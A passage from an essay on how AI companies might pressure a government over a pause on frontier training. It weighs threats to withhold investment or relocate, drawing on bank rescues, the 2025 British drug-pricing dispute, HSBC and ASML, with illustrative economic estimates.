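French bankers talked daily with one another and with regulators, and together they designed a fund to keep credit flowing. Danish banks paid into a shared guarantee fund backed by the state. By 2011 both governments had made a small net gain on their rescues. In Germany the industry was split between commercial, co-operative and savings banks with little loyalty to each other, and co-operation collapsed after the head of Deutsche Bank said he would be ashamed to take public money. The German state had lost €16.6 billion by 2011. Irish banks approached their government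 alone or in pairs, never as an industry, and the rescue cost the state €35.7 billion, or 22 per cent of a year's national income.

Woll likens the situation to a game of chicken, in which the first side to give way loses. Both sides needed to avoid a banking collapse, but the banks were too disorganised to give way even if they had wanted to, so the government had to. The size of the Irish bill had other causes, including official misjudgements and, in Woll's account, deception by some banks. Woll attributes the German failure to a divided industry, while Culpepper and Reinke attribute it to a bank with income abroad, and both factors probably contributed.

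A pause could put AI companies in a similar position if it depended on them agreeing on something, such as a common way of proving that nobody is doing a forbidden training run. If they never agreed, the government would have to develop the method at its own expense or do without. But the German and Irish governments paid because a bank can collapse over a weekend. A delay in designing an inspection system would put less pressure on a government, unless it already believed that somebody was evading the pause.

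### The British medicines dispute of 2025

On 10 September 2025 MSD, as the American company Merck & Co. is known abroad, scrapped a £1 billion research centre in London. Two days later AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge (MedNous, *Merck drops UK investment*). AstraZeneca had already abandoned a £450 million vaccine plant in Liverpool in January, blaming reduced state support (European Pharmaceutical Review), and the American company Eli Lilly had paused a London laboratory. The four projects were together worth more than £1.7 billion, according to Kollewe (2025) in *UK patients 'suffering' as big pharma firms scrap projects*.

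The companies were in dispute with the government over the price of medicines. Under a voluntary scheme they repay part of what the National Health Service (NHS) spends on branded drugs, and they wanted to repay less. They also objected to the limit on what the NHS will normally pay for a new drug, which had stayed at £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life since 1999. Talks over the summer failed. The government had offered £1 billion over three years, which would still have left the industry repaying £13.5 billion over the life of the scheme.

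Whether this was a capital strike depends on what the companies said they wanted and offered. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records some of their answers at an emergency hearing on 16 September. MSD's British head, Ben Lucas, attributed the decision partly to a global restructuring and partly to the difficulty of doing business in Britain. Tom Keith-Roach of AstraZeneca said the Cambridge pause followed the loss of a patent on the company's biggest British product, and that the British market had not been the primary factor in any of its recent decisions. When an MP asked whether the announcements were simply an effective negotiating tactic, Keith-Roach replied that companies were responding to better rewards in other countries. The head of the industry association said he had a list of about twenty such losses over ten years.

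These denials are some evidence, but a company that admitted to using jobs as leverage would expect public anger. At the same hearing, Keith-Roach listed the changes that would "unlock investment" in Britain, including a settlement on repayments and a higher limit on prices. So the industry made demands and suggested it would invest if the government met them, which comes close to the definition, although no witness promised to bring back a particular project.

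Less than three months later, the companies got much of what they had asked for. On 1 December the British government agreed to pay 25 per cent more for new medicines. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the government also capped the repayment rate on newer drugs at 15 per cent until the end of 2028, down from 22.9 per cent. The full text, the US trade representative's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), raises the price limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 and commits Britain to doubling its spending on new medicines as a share of national income by 2036.

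Britain made this agreement with the United States. President Trump had threatened a 100 per cent tariff on medicines, as DLA Piper's *UK pharma gets a festive boost with US tariff-free deal* (2025) explains, and in return for the British concessions he exempted British medicines until January 2029. USTR's *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025) presents the result as a success for his campaign to make other countries pay more for drugs. BioCentury's *New U.K.-U.S. trade deal eases industry rebate burden* (2025) instead describes the repayments as a grievance that had led companies to halt British projects.

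American pressure probably did more to bring about the deal. Britain had promised Washington in May, four months before MSD's announcement, that it would improve conditions for drug companies. At a second hearing in October, also published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the science minister said that some price increase was inevitable and described Trump's wish for higher prices as part of the negotiation. A health minister added that the American talks had superseded those with the industry.

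The halted projects may have made it easier for British ministers to accept terms that would cost the NHS money. The industry had also long demanded the cut in repayments, and the government had refused to go nearly so far in the summer. Only records of what ministers discussed would show how much the projects influenced them. The arrangement doesn't oblige the companies to revive any of the projects.

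A powerful foreign government was thus asking for much the same thing as the companies. American AI developers might get similar support from Washington if Britain or another ally imposed a pause on them. Such support would be harder to get if the United States imposed the pause, since no foreign government has comparable means of putting pressure on Washington.

### What a paused developer could still withhold

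If a national pause forbids a developer from training models larger than its existing ones, the developer cannot gain leverage by threatening to stop, because the government wants it to stop. Unlike a drug company, which can withhold a laboratory that ministers are hoping for, a paused AI company has to find leverage in the rest of its business.

An AI company could refuse to build data centres that the pause still allows, such as those for running finished models. The government would lose construction work and later tax revenue, and the company would lose capacity that it might need when the pause ended. But a company that can't train its next model needs less compute, so it may lose little by cancelling. That makes the threat easy to carry out, but it also gives ministers reason to doubt that the company would build the data centres even if they gave way. Some ministers might not mind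 losing them, because inspectors would have fewer large clusters to monitor.

Withdrawing existing models from customers would do harm much sooner. Firms and public offices that had built their work around a model would have to replace it quickly, and they would complain to the government as well as to the company. The company would give up its main income when it had no new model to sell. As with the banks, a developer that earned most of its revenue abroad could withstand this for longer. A milder version would be to stop selling to government agencies, or to launch new products in other countries first.

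A hiring freeze does a company little harm, especially when it has less research to do. A company can attract a lot of press coverage even when few jobs are affected. MSD's decision put about 125 scientists' jobs at risk, and MPs called an emergency hearing, though they were also worried about the wider run of cancellations. Layoffs are riskier for an AI developer because its former researchers could join a rival or help the government enforce the pause, and the company would struggle to rebuild the team afterwards.

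The company's remaining option is to co-operate less on security. A government running a pause would want to hear about new ways of getting round the compute limit, attempts to steal model weights and dangerous abilities found in existing models. The law can require reports and inspections, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer what they know, and the government may have few people who could work it out themselves. This puts the company in a position like HSBC's, because the government wants something it can't simply order the company to provide. Holding back would cost the company little money at first, but could cost it a great deal later if thieves took the weights or ministers responded with harsher inspections. It would also strengthen the case for the pause, because a company that is careless about security is harder to trust with more powerful models. Some of its staff might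 also object in public.

### The trouble with striking alone

All of this assumes that the company can bear the cost long enough to win a concession. If it withdraws a service alone, its customers go to its rivals, who also benefit from any concession it wins.

Suppose three developers each earn $10 billion a year from selling access to their models. Withdrawing the service for three months would cost a developer $2.5 billion, and ending the pause early would be worth $4 billion to each of them. Suppose also that the chance of an early end rises by 10 percentage points if one company withdraws its service, 50 points if two do, and 70 points if all three do.

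A company acting alone would spend $2.5 billion for an expected gain of $0.4 billion, so it wouldn't do it. If all three withdrew their services, each would gain $2.8 billion on average, or $0.3 billion after the cost. But if two had already withdrawn, the third would do better to keep selling. It would expect to gain $2 billion from the others' efforts without spending anything, and it would pick up their customers too. The companies could try to solve this with a binding agreement, but an agreement among competitors to withhold services might well break competition law.

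Not all drug companies held back investment in 2025. A newspaper article published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) lists halted projects, but it also reports that the American company Moderna had opened a vaccine plant in Oxfordshire in May and that Germany's BioNTech was going ahead with a ten-year, £1 billion partnership with the British government. A pause would divide AI companies at least as much, and those that lost least from it would gladly take customers from a rival that withheld investment.

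A joint strike is therefore unlikely, but Lindblom's recoil could still lead several companies to cancel data centres at the same time, each for its own reasons. Any of them could then offer to build again if the government relaxed the limit. A minister would struggle to tell whether such an offer was sincere, and whether the companies had cancelled in protest or because of lower demand.

Rivals are less of a problem for a company that withholds security co-operation. A company that stops volunteering information to the government doesn't lose customers, at least while the public doesn't know. The government could change that by reserving its own contracts for companies that co-operate.

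## What a government would lose if AI investment fell

When a company cancels a data centre, the government needs some idea of what the country has lost. Lindblom's argument implies that the size of this loss affects policy even when no company has made a threat. AI investment in the United States is enormous, but a pause would remove only part of it, and losing some of that part would barely reduce American output.

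### Spending and growth

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Most of this pays for chips and data centres, though some goes to things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

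The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 per cent, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to AI investment. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

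Investment figures can overstate what the country would lose, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so neither placing nor cancelling the order changes GDP. Cancelling the building meant to house the servers would reduce GDP, because American builders would have done the work.

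Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 vary widely, depending on how economists treat imports. Jason Furman, who advised Barack Obama on economics, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have allowed more growth elsewhere. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, subtracted imports and concluded that AI investment contributed almost nothing to growth in 2025.

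*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reports an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate leaves out the investment that offsets these imports, so Kommersant is wrong to infer that AI investment is holding the economy back. Subtracting the estimate from Slok's 1.3 points wouldn't give a reliable net figure, because the two may cover different goods and quarters. The net contribution of AI investment is probably positive, because construction and much of the software are American, but smaller than the headline numbers.

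AI investment also takes workers and materials away from other projects. The economist Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames competition from data centres for a decline in home building. If fewer data centres were built, housing and factories would get some of these workers and materials back. The losses would still come before the gains, because a housing project takes months to start, even though an electrician can change sites in a week.

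### What a pause would leave running

Existing models would stay on sale under a pause like Barnett's, and customers seem likely to keep paying for them. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budget. They weren't asked about a pause, though, and some may be paying now because they expect better models soon.

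The share of investment that depends on training is much harder to estimate. The best public estimate covers only OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the research and training money went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A pause that limited only the largest training runs would therefore affect far less spending than one that also restricted research.

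The share has probably fallen since 2024 as sales have grown. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei used a simplified model of an AI company with an even split between training and serving. Neither figure describes the four big spenders well, because their data centres also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

Companies can also switch chips between research and serving customers. Suppose a company uses 40 chips for research and training and 60 to serve customers. If a pause frees 20 of the research chips, the company can serve a third more customers without buying anything, so it may also postpone buying chips to serve customers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, expects something like this if progress slows. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that the big spenders would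 stop building data centres and "digest what they have".

### An illustrative sum

Suppose that the four companies plan to spend $725 billion in a year, that 40 per cent of it is for training and research, and that a pause halves that part. Investment would then fall by $145 billion, or a little over 0.4 per cent of American GDP. This takes GDP as roughly $32.5 trillion a year, based on about $31 trillion in late 2025 plus growth and inflation since then. The assumptions are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

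| Share of spending on training and research | Loss if a pause halves it | Loss if a pause ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $73 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $145 billion (0.4%) |
| 40% | $145 billion (0.4%) | $290 billion (0.9%) |
| 70% | $254 billion (0.8%) | $508 billion (1.6%) |

Imports would reduce the damage. If 60 per cent of the lost $145 billion would have been spent on foreign equipment, American output would fall directly by only $58 billion, or less than 0.2 per cent of GDP. The four companies also build abroad, so other countries would bear some of the remaining loss.

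Other omissions, however, make the sum too low. It counts only the four companies and leaves out what builders and suppliers would have spent from their earnings. It also leaves out the purchases that companies might postpone once research chips could be used to serve customers.

The effect on growth could be larger than the sum suggests, even if no company cancelled any investment. Growth measures the change in output, so a company that spends $100 billion every year adds to growth only in the first year. AI investment has added to growth because it has been rising fast. A pause that held investment at its present level would end that contribution.

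Much would depend on the state of the economy when the pause began. In late 2026 the American economy was growing well above the roughly 2 per cent that some Federal Reserve officials consider safe for inflation, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*, and economists expected the central bank to raise interest rates. At such a moment a modest fall in AI investment would slow demand and reduce the need for higher rates. In a weak economy the same fall could help to start a recession.

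### Jobs and tax revenue

Data centres employ many people during construction and few afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and that it would need about 100 full-time staff when finished. A pause would mainly threaten the construction jobs. Baker describes a shortage of building workers, so many people who lost these jobs could find other work, though they might have to leave Abilene.

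The developers employ thousands of people, few for companies of their value. The larger technology companies employ far more, but heavy investment doesn't necessarily protect those jobs. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 staff to save money, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

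Lower investment could increase federal tax revenue for a while. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. A profitable company that spends $10 billion on servers therefore cuts that year's tax bill by $2.1 billion at the 21 per cent corporate rate. If it cancels the order, the government collects that $2.1 billion now but loses the tax on whatever the servers would have earned later.

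State and local governments are more exposed. California depends heavily on income tax from high earners, whose pay and capital gains rise and fall with technology share prices. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, taxes the computer equipment inside them. The equipment would stay during a pause, but it loses taxable value as it ages, so the county relies on companies replacing it.

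### Share prices

Americans could lose much more through the stock market than through cancelled construction. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2025 that a crash as large as the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She estimated that it would also cut GDP growth by about 2 percentage points, not counting any fall in investment.

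Much smaller falls would also matter. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) found that people spend about 3.2 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a lasting loss of $4.5 trillion would reduce annual consumer spending by $144 billion, about the same as the lost investment in the example. Consumption may be unusually sensitive to share prices at present. Wages rose only 0.6 per cent after inflation over the year to the third quarter, and The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, a fuller version of Baker's article, argues that richer households are probably spending out of their gains on shares.

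Investors gave some indication of what they feared on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Chip makers took the heaviest losses. A leading index of their shares fell 5.9 per cent but was still up 57 per cent for the year, according to *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 per cent. But the S&P 500, which tracks large American companies, fell only 0.5 per cent, and more of its members rose than fell, Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

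Shares in ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, business software companies that had suffered from fears of AI competition, rose by 4 to 7.4 per cent. Roytburg found that Alphabet and Microsoft were also up that morning, which fits Luria's view that the big spenders could earn more for a time by building less. Industry's losses from a slowdown would therefore be uneven, and many would fall on shareholders in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, who don't vote in American elections.

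One day's share prices are poor evidence of how a real pause would affect markets. Oil was above $105 a barrel and the yield on ten-year government bonds reached 5 per cent for the first time since 2023, so shares might have fallen anyway. Many investors also doubted that anyone would slow down. If the essay caused the whole fall by raising investors' estimate of the chance of a serious slowdown by 10 percentage points, then a slowdown that was certain to happen would take about 5 per cent off the S&P 500 and 59 per cent off chip shares. If it raised the estimate by 20 points, both figures would halve.

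Debt could spread the losses. PYMNTS calculates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), the analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya warns that the leases, debts and power contracts would remain if demand for compute slowed. These commitments also help tie companies to their sites. Microsoft or Alphabet could pay them with income from other business, but a smaller company that borrowed to rent chips to AI developers might default, and its lenders would share the loss.

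However, investment may fall even without a pause. The technology giants lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results as AI costs mounted, Finance.ua reports. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. The cost of a pause includes only the losses that would not have happened without it. But if the market fell soon after a pause began, companies would have a strong incentive to blame the pause for the whole fall, and few voters could tell how much of it the pause had caused.

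### What officials believe they would lose

Officials act on what they expect to happen, and they can be wrong. The political scientists Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor centre their account of structural power on this point in *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas* (2014). Their case is the 40 per cent tax on unusually high mining profits that Kevin Rudd's Australian government announced in May 2010. Treasury officials thought such a tax would do little harm to investment, and the companies couldn't move the ore abroad. The companies said they would shelve projects, and they spent about A$22 million on advertising. Rudd's party removed him in June, and his successor, Julia Gillard, quickly agreed a much weaker tax with the three largest miners.

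Bell and Hindmoor argue that the companies' influence depended on persuasion as well as their economic position. Their threat became more effective as voters and politicians came to believe that the tax endangered investment. *Taming the City?* (2015), the pair's later study of British banking, describes banks losing this kind of influence. Before 2008, ministers saw large banks as a source of prosperity and regulated them lightly. After the crash, officials saw the same banks as a danger and were less swayed by warnings about the cost of tougher rules.

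American officials have said publicly that they depend on AI investment. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He wrote on X that a reversal would risk recession and that the country must not go backwards. His warning is close to Lindblom's argument, and he had influence over the policy. However, the "half" was a figure for investment, and an official who relied on Hatzius's estimate would have had much less to fear. Companies that want to prevent a pause therefore have good reason to quote the larger number.

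Earlier that month Sacks had also ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, arguing that if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place. The two remarks are consistent, because an official can believe that the country needs the industry without believing that it needs any particular company. Such an official would worry about a pause that stopped all the developers, but would be less swayed by one developer's threat to leave.

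President Trump's statements fit Lindblom's argument less well, because he has objected to a slowdown mainly because of China, not the risk of recession. He does take credit for growth. On the day the first estimate of third-quarter growth was published, he told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well", according to Rainey. Yet Reuters contrasts that growth with his record-low approval ratings. The political reward for growth that Lindblom assumed is smaller if most households don't feel any better off, though they might still notice a fall in their retirement savings.

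### When voters pay attention

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers a reason to think officials could hold out. He compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got what they wanted when the public took little interest. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise and often left the details to committees where business was well represented. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, politicians could win votes by opposing business, and managers' expertise counted for less.

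On this argument, AI companies would have the least influence at the start of a pause, when public attention was greatest, and would regain influence as attention moved on. But the Australian miners won one of the most publicized political fights in their country's recent history, and they added to the publicity themselves. Attention hurts businesses when the public is hostile to them. The miners turned part of the public against the tax, especially in the mining states, where many people believed their jobs depended on the industry.

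Few Americans favour rapid AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Local anger about data centres has grown since, and residents of some towns would welcome fewer of them.

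Neither question mentioned economic losses. People who favour slower AI in general may change their minds when a pension fund reports a loss or a half-built site closes, and a company campaigning against a pause would advertise those cases. It would have fewer workers to feature than the mining companies had, because AI developers employ so few people. It could also appeal to shareholders, who are more numerous, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of shares. These households' complaints would reach officials quickly, and would probably do more to win a quiet change to the rules than to turn the public against the pause.

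## When a threat to leave is credible

A threat to leave works only if officials believe the company would go. The threat is credible if the company would be better off leaving than staying once officials have refused its demands. A paused AI developer therefore has to compare what it could earn abroad, minus the cost of the move and any penalties, with what it would earn by staying, selling its existing models and waiting for the pause to end.

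A developer's threat to leave may not be credible even if it would lose most of its value in a pause, because it might lose even more by leaving.

### A worked example

Suppose frontier work is worth $2 billion a month to a developer, rebuilding its operation abroad takes 18 months, and moving costs $20 billion. The developer can sell its existing models whether it stays or leaves, so that income doesn't affect the choice.

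A company that moves abroad can't do frontier work anywhere while it rebuilds. After the pause ends, it could have done the same work at home, so it gains only in the months between opening abroad and the end of the pause.

| Length of pause | Months of frontier work gained | Value of that work | Value less moving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 | $12 billion | −$8 billion |
| 28 months | 10 | $20 billion | $0 |
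| 36 months | 18 | $36 billion | $16 billion |
| 60 months | 42 | $84 billion | $64 billion |

The move yields $12 billion under a 24-month pause, which is less than it costs, and $84 billion under a 60-month pause. It is profitable only if the pause lasts longer than 28 months.

The table assumes that nobody stops the company. Let *p* be the chance that the move succeeds, *v* the monthly value of the work, *L* the length of the pause, *r* the time needed to rebuild and *C* the cost of moving. For any pause longer than *r*, the move pays when

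*p* × *v* × (*L* − *r*) > *C*.

If the government has an 80 per cent chance of blocking the move, *p* is 0.2 and the expected yield under a 60-month pause falls from $84 billion to $16.8 billion. The move again doesn't pay unless the pause lasts more than 68 months. But this assumes that the company spends the full $20 billion before it learns whether it can leave. If it would find out after spending $5 billion, trying to move would gain it $8.8 billion on average, so even a likely refusal might not deter it.

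The chance that firms will block a pause depends partly on the government's choices. Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, argue that firms' structural power comes from their options for leaving, and that states and businesses compete to shape those options. European privacy regulators, for example, restricted transfers of data abroad and extended their rules to foreign companies, so a firm could no longer escape the rules by moving overseas. Companies have also shaped these options by influencing international accounting standards, which narrowed the differences between European and American rules and made it easier to move between the two.

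### Why the expected length matters

A company decides whether to leave based on how long it expects the pause to last, which may differ from the length set in law. Suppose the law sets a 24-month pause, but the company sees a 30 per cent chance that the government will extend it to 60 months. The expected yield from moving at once is then $33.6 billion, and a move that didn't pay under the official timetable now does. A government that promises to lift the pause "when it is safe", with no date, may unintentionally encourage companies to leave.

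A fixed end date weakens the threat to leave over time, provided that companies believe the date. Under a 60-month pause, the developer's threat is credible at the start but no longer credible after 32 months, because only 28 remain. A government can therefore outlast the threat if it can hold out through the early period. If it instead renews the pause a year at a time, companies may keep expecting several more years, and the threat may never fade.

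Preparation also makes leaving worthwhile under shorter pauses. A developer with a half-built site abroad might need only six months and $5 billion to finish the move, in which case it would gain from leaving under any pause longer than eight and a half months. Companies that expect a pause therefore have reason to start building elsewhere before it becomes law.

A company that expects the pause to collapse has less reason to relocate. If it thinks lobbying will end a 60-month pause after 20 months, moving would gain it two months of work, worth $4 billion. A company that is confident in its influence at home would therefore be less willing to carry out its threat.

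### An alternative worse than the deal

Having somewhere else to go doesn't always help in a negotiation. Suppose two parties are dividing $10 billion and would split it equally if neither had an alternative. One then receives an outside offer of $3 billion. An older model gives each party the value of its alternative and splits the rest equally, so the party with the offer would get $3 billion plus half of the remaining $7 billion, or $6.5 billion.

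Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue instead that an outside offer changes the split only if it is worth more than the party can already expect from a deal. This is the outside option principle. A party that can expect $5 billion would lose by leaving for $3 billion, so nobody should believe its threat to leave, and the split stays equal. If the offer were $7 billion, the party would take it unless the other side matched it. In their experiment, in which people bargained with each other, the principle predicted the results well compared with the older method.

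In the 24-month case, leaving is worth $8 billion less to the developer than staying, so a government that knew the figures could ignore the threat. Under the 60-month pause, leaving is worth $64 billion more than staying, and a government that wanted to keep the company would have to offer about that much. It could do this without abandoning the pause by shortening it to 28 months, which would give the developer back 32 months of work at $2 billion each. The principle therefore limits what a developer can gain from a credible threat, and rules out any gain from an empty one.

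A company's earnings during the dispute are separate from its ability to leave. A developer with good sales of existing models can let talks drag on even if it has nowhere to go, which strengthens its bargaining position. HSBC had a similar strength when it refused state capital in 2008.

### What the government cannot see

In practice, unlike in the example, a company knows its relocation costs far better than the government does, and it has a reason to understate them. Ministers are therefore likely to hear much the same warning from a developer that would gain $64 billion by leaving as from one that would lose $8 billion.

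Policymakers can pay more attention to what the company does. Buying land abroad or ordering a second set of chips costs money that a bluffing company would rather not spend. But it might still spend the money if doing so could help end the pause. Ending a 24-month pause at the outset would be worth $48 billion to the developer. If buying a foreign site for $1 billion raised the chance of that by 5 percentage points, the expected gain would be $2.4 billion, so a company with no intention of leaving might still buy the site.

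Ministers who can't tell whether the threat is real have to estimate how likely the company is to leave. If they put the chance at 20 per cent and the loss to the country at $50 billion, the expected loss from refusing is $10 billion. Giving way makes sense only if it would do less harm than that. The harm includes the danger that the pause was meant to reduce and the threats that other companies would make after seeing one succeed.

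Research on American business subsidies gives some idea of how often a company would stay if a government refused its demands. States and cities offer tax breaks and grants to companies that might otherwise go elsewhere, and economists have tried to estimate how many would have made the same choice without the money. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development* (Bartik 2018) reviews 34 estimates from 30 studies and concludes that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive them. A government therefore pays between 4 and 50 companies for each decision it changes. Bartik thinks many of the studies overestimate the percentage.

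*The Realities of Economic Development Subsidies* (2018), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites a study of property tax breaks in Texas. Only 15 per cent of the companies needed the break in order to invest, and some applied after they had finished the project. The report also describes the food company ConAgra, which moved from Omaha to Chicago in 2015 although Nebraska had offered it more. Its chief executive cited the strategic needs of the business. Governments can therefore pay companies that were never going to leave, and an incentive may not keep a company that has other reasons to move.

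These percentages are rough. *Estimating the Influence of Incentives* (2020) notes that many studies infer the effect of incentives from later differences in job growth, without looking at individual decisions. The percentages also concern fairly small sums. State and local taxes average less than 2 per cent of the cost of doing business, according to the Center for American Progress, while a pause would stop a developer's most important work, so a larger share of companies might leave. Bartik's estimates are a good reason to doubt a company that threatens to leave over a minor cost, but they give much less guidance about how companies would respond to a five-year ban.

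Uncertainty can also hurt the company. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer wants the goods. Normally, a buyer who doesn't want them much can show this by being slow to reply. If the seller can break off the talks and sell elsewhere, delay no longer works as a signal. Keen buyers then can't all accept immediately, and the seller may end up worse off for having the alternative. A developer's negotiations with a government are more complicated, but its freedom to leave could also make an agreement harder to reach.

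### After the money is spent

A company's leverage also depends on when it makes the threat. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how agreements between multinational companies and host governments tended to break down over time, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, the government needs its money and skills, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it. The risk of failure has passed, local officials have learned more about the business, and the original terms start to look too generous. The government then raises taxes, demands a share of ownership or, in some cases, nationalises the mine.

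An AI developer that has already built large data centres at home is in a similar position, at least with its buildings and power connections. If it moved, it would have to abandon or sell them, probably at a loss. But chips age within a few years, so the company has to keep investing, and each new round gives it another chance to build elsewhere. The government therefore gains power over existing data centres but still has to bargain for the next ones.

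The company would face the same problem in its new home. A country that wanted a frontier developer might offer cheap power and light rules, then demand more once the company had rebuilt there and couldn't easily move again. Under a 36-month pause, the move in the example yields $36 billion, more than the $20 billion it costs. If the developer expected its new host to take half of that yield, it would be left with $18 billion and would do better to stay. A small country with a reputation for keeping its promises might therefore attract the company more than a larger one offering better terms.

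### HSBC's headquarters review

HSBC began to review the location of its headquarters in April 2015 (DW, *HSBC stays in London*, 2016). The British bank levy, a tax on banks' balance sheets, was a key part of the review, according to Uttley (*HSBC to remain headquartered in London*, 2016), and some investors were encouraging a move. Hong Kong was a plausible destination because it had been home to HSBC's head office until 1992 (Sheffield, *Why is HSBC really keeping its global headquarters in the UK?*, 2016) and was still the bank's main source of profit.

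In July 2015 the British Chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the levy would fall gradually and that banks would instead pay an 8 per cent surcharge on profits. The following February, HSBC's board voted unanimously to stay in London.

The Daily Telegraph's *HSBC to keep its HQ in Britain* (2016) concluded that the government's softer approach to regulation appeared to have swayed the board. That is plausible, but other banks were also subject to the levy and wanted it cut. HSBC never openly made staying conditional on a change, and Euronews' *London beats Hong Kong to keep HSBC headquarters* (2016) reported that the bank had not threatened the government over the levy. HSBC's own announcement (2016) praised London's legal system, regulation and skilled workforce and didn't mention the levy, though the review's criteria included "financial impact".

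A review of this kind lets a company remind ministers that it could leave, without saying that it will. HSBC had held one every three years, but it ended the practice and said it would reconsider only if circumstances changed materially.

HSBC's chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, warned that the bank would reconsider its decision to keep its headquarters in London if Britain voted to leave the European Union. Britain did so in June 2016, and HSBC stayed. The bank's shares had risen by more than 4 per cent when it announced the original decision, which suggests that investors didn't expect much profit from moving, though a single day's rise may have had other causes.

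A paused developer would have more to move than HSBC did. The bank could have moved its head office and kept its British branches open, but a developer would have to move the forbidden work itself or restart it elsewhere.

### ASML and Project Beethoven

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. In March 2024 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, publicly complained about government policy (Data Center Dynamics, *Dutch government pledges $2.7bn investment package to stop ASML fleeing the country*). Sources at ASML indicated that the company might expand abroad because of strict immigration policy and too little spending on infrastructure (Houtzager 2024, *Project Beethoven*). Shell and Unilever had already moved their headquarters to Britain (NL Times), so Dutch ministers knew that a large company might leave.

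On 28 March the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion package to improve housing, transport, technical education and the electricity supply around Eindhoven, where ASML is based. According to NL Times' *Over €2.5 billion confirmed for Eindhoven area, technical education*, the national growth fund provided €1.28 billion, the cabinet added €450 million, and the region was to find the remaining €780 million. Digitimes reported that the government also proposed dropping a planned tax on share buybacks.

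ASML promised little in return. Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024) reported that the company welcomed the plan but said it was still deciding where to grow. Some weeks later, *ASML Could Stay in the Netherlands with Further Investments*, a post by AleksandarK on the technology site TechPowerUp, described a potential deal under which the company would stay and create 20,000 jobs. ASML kept its headquarters in the Netherlands.

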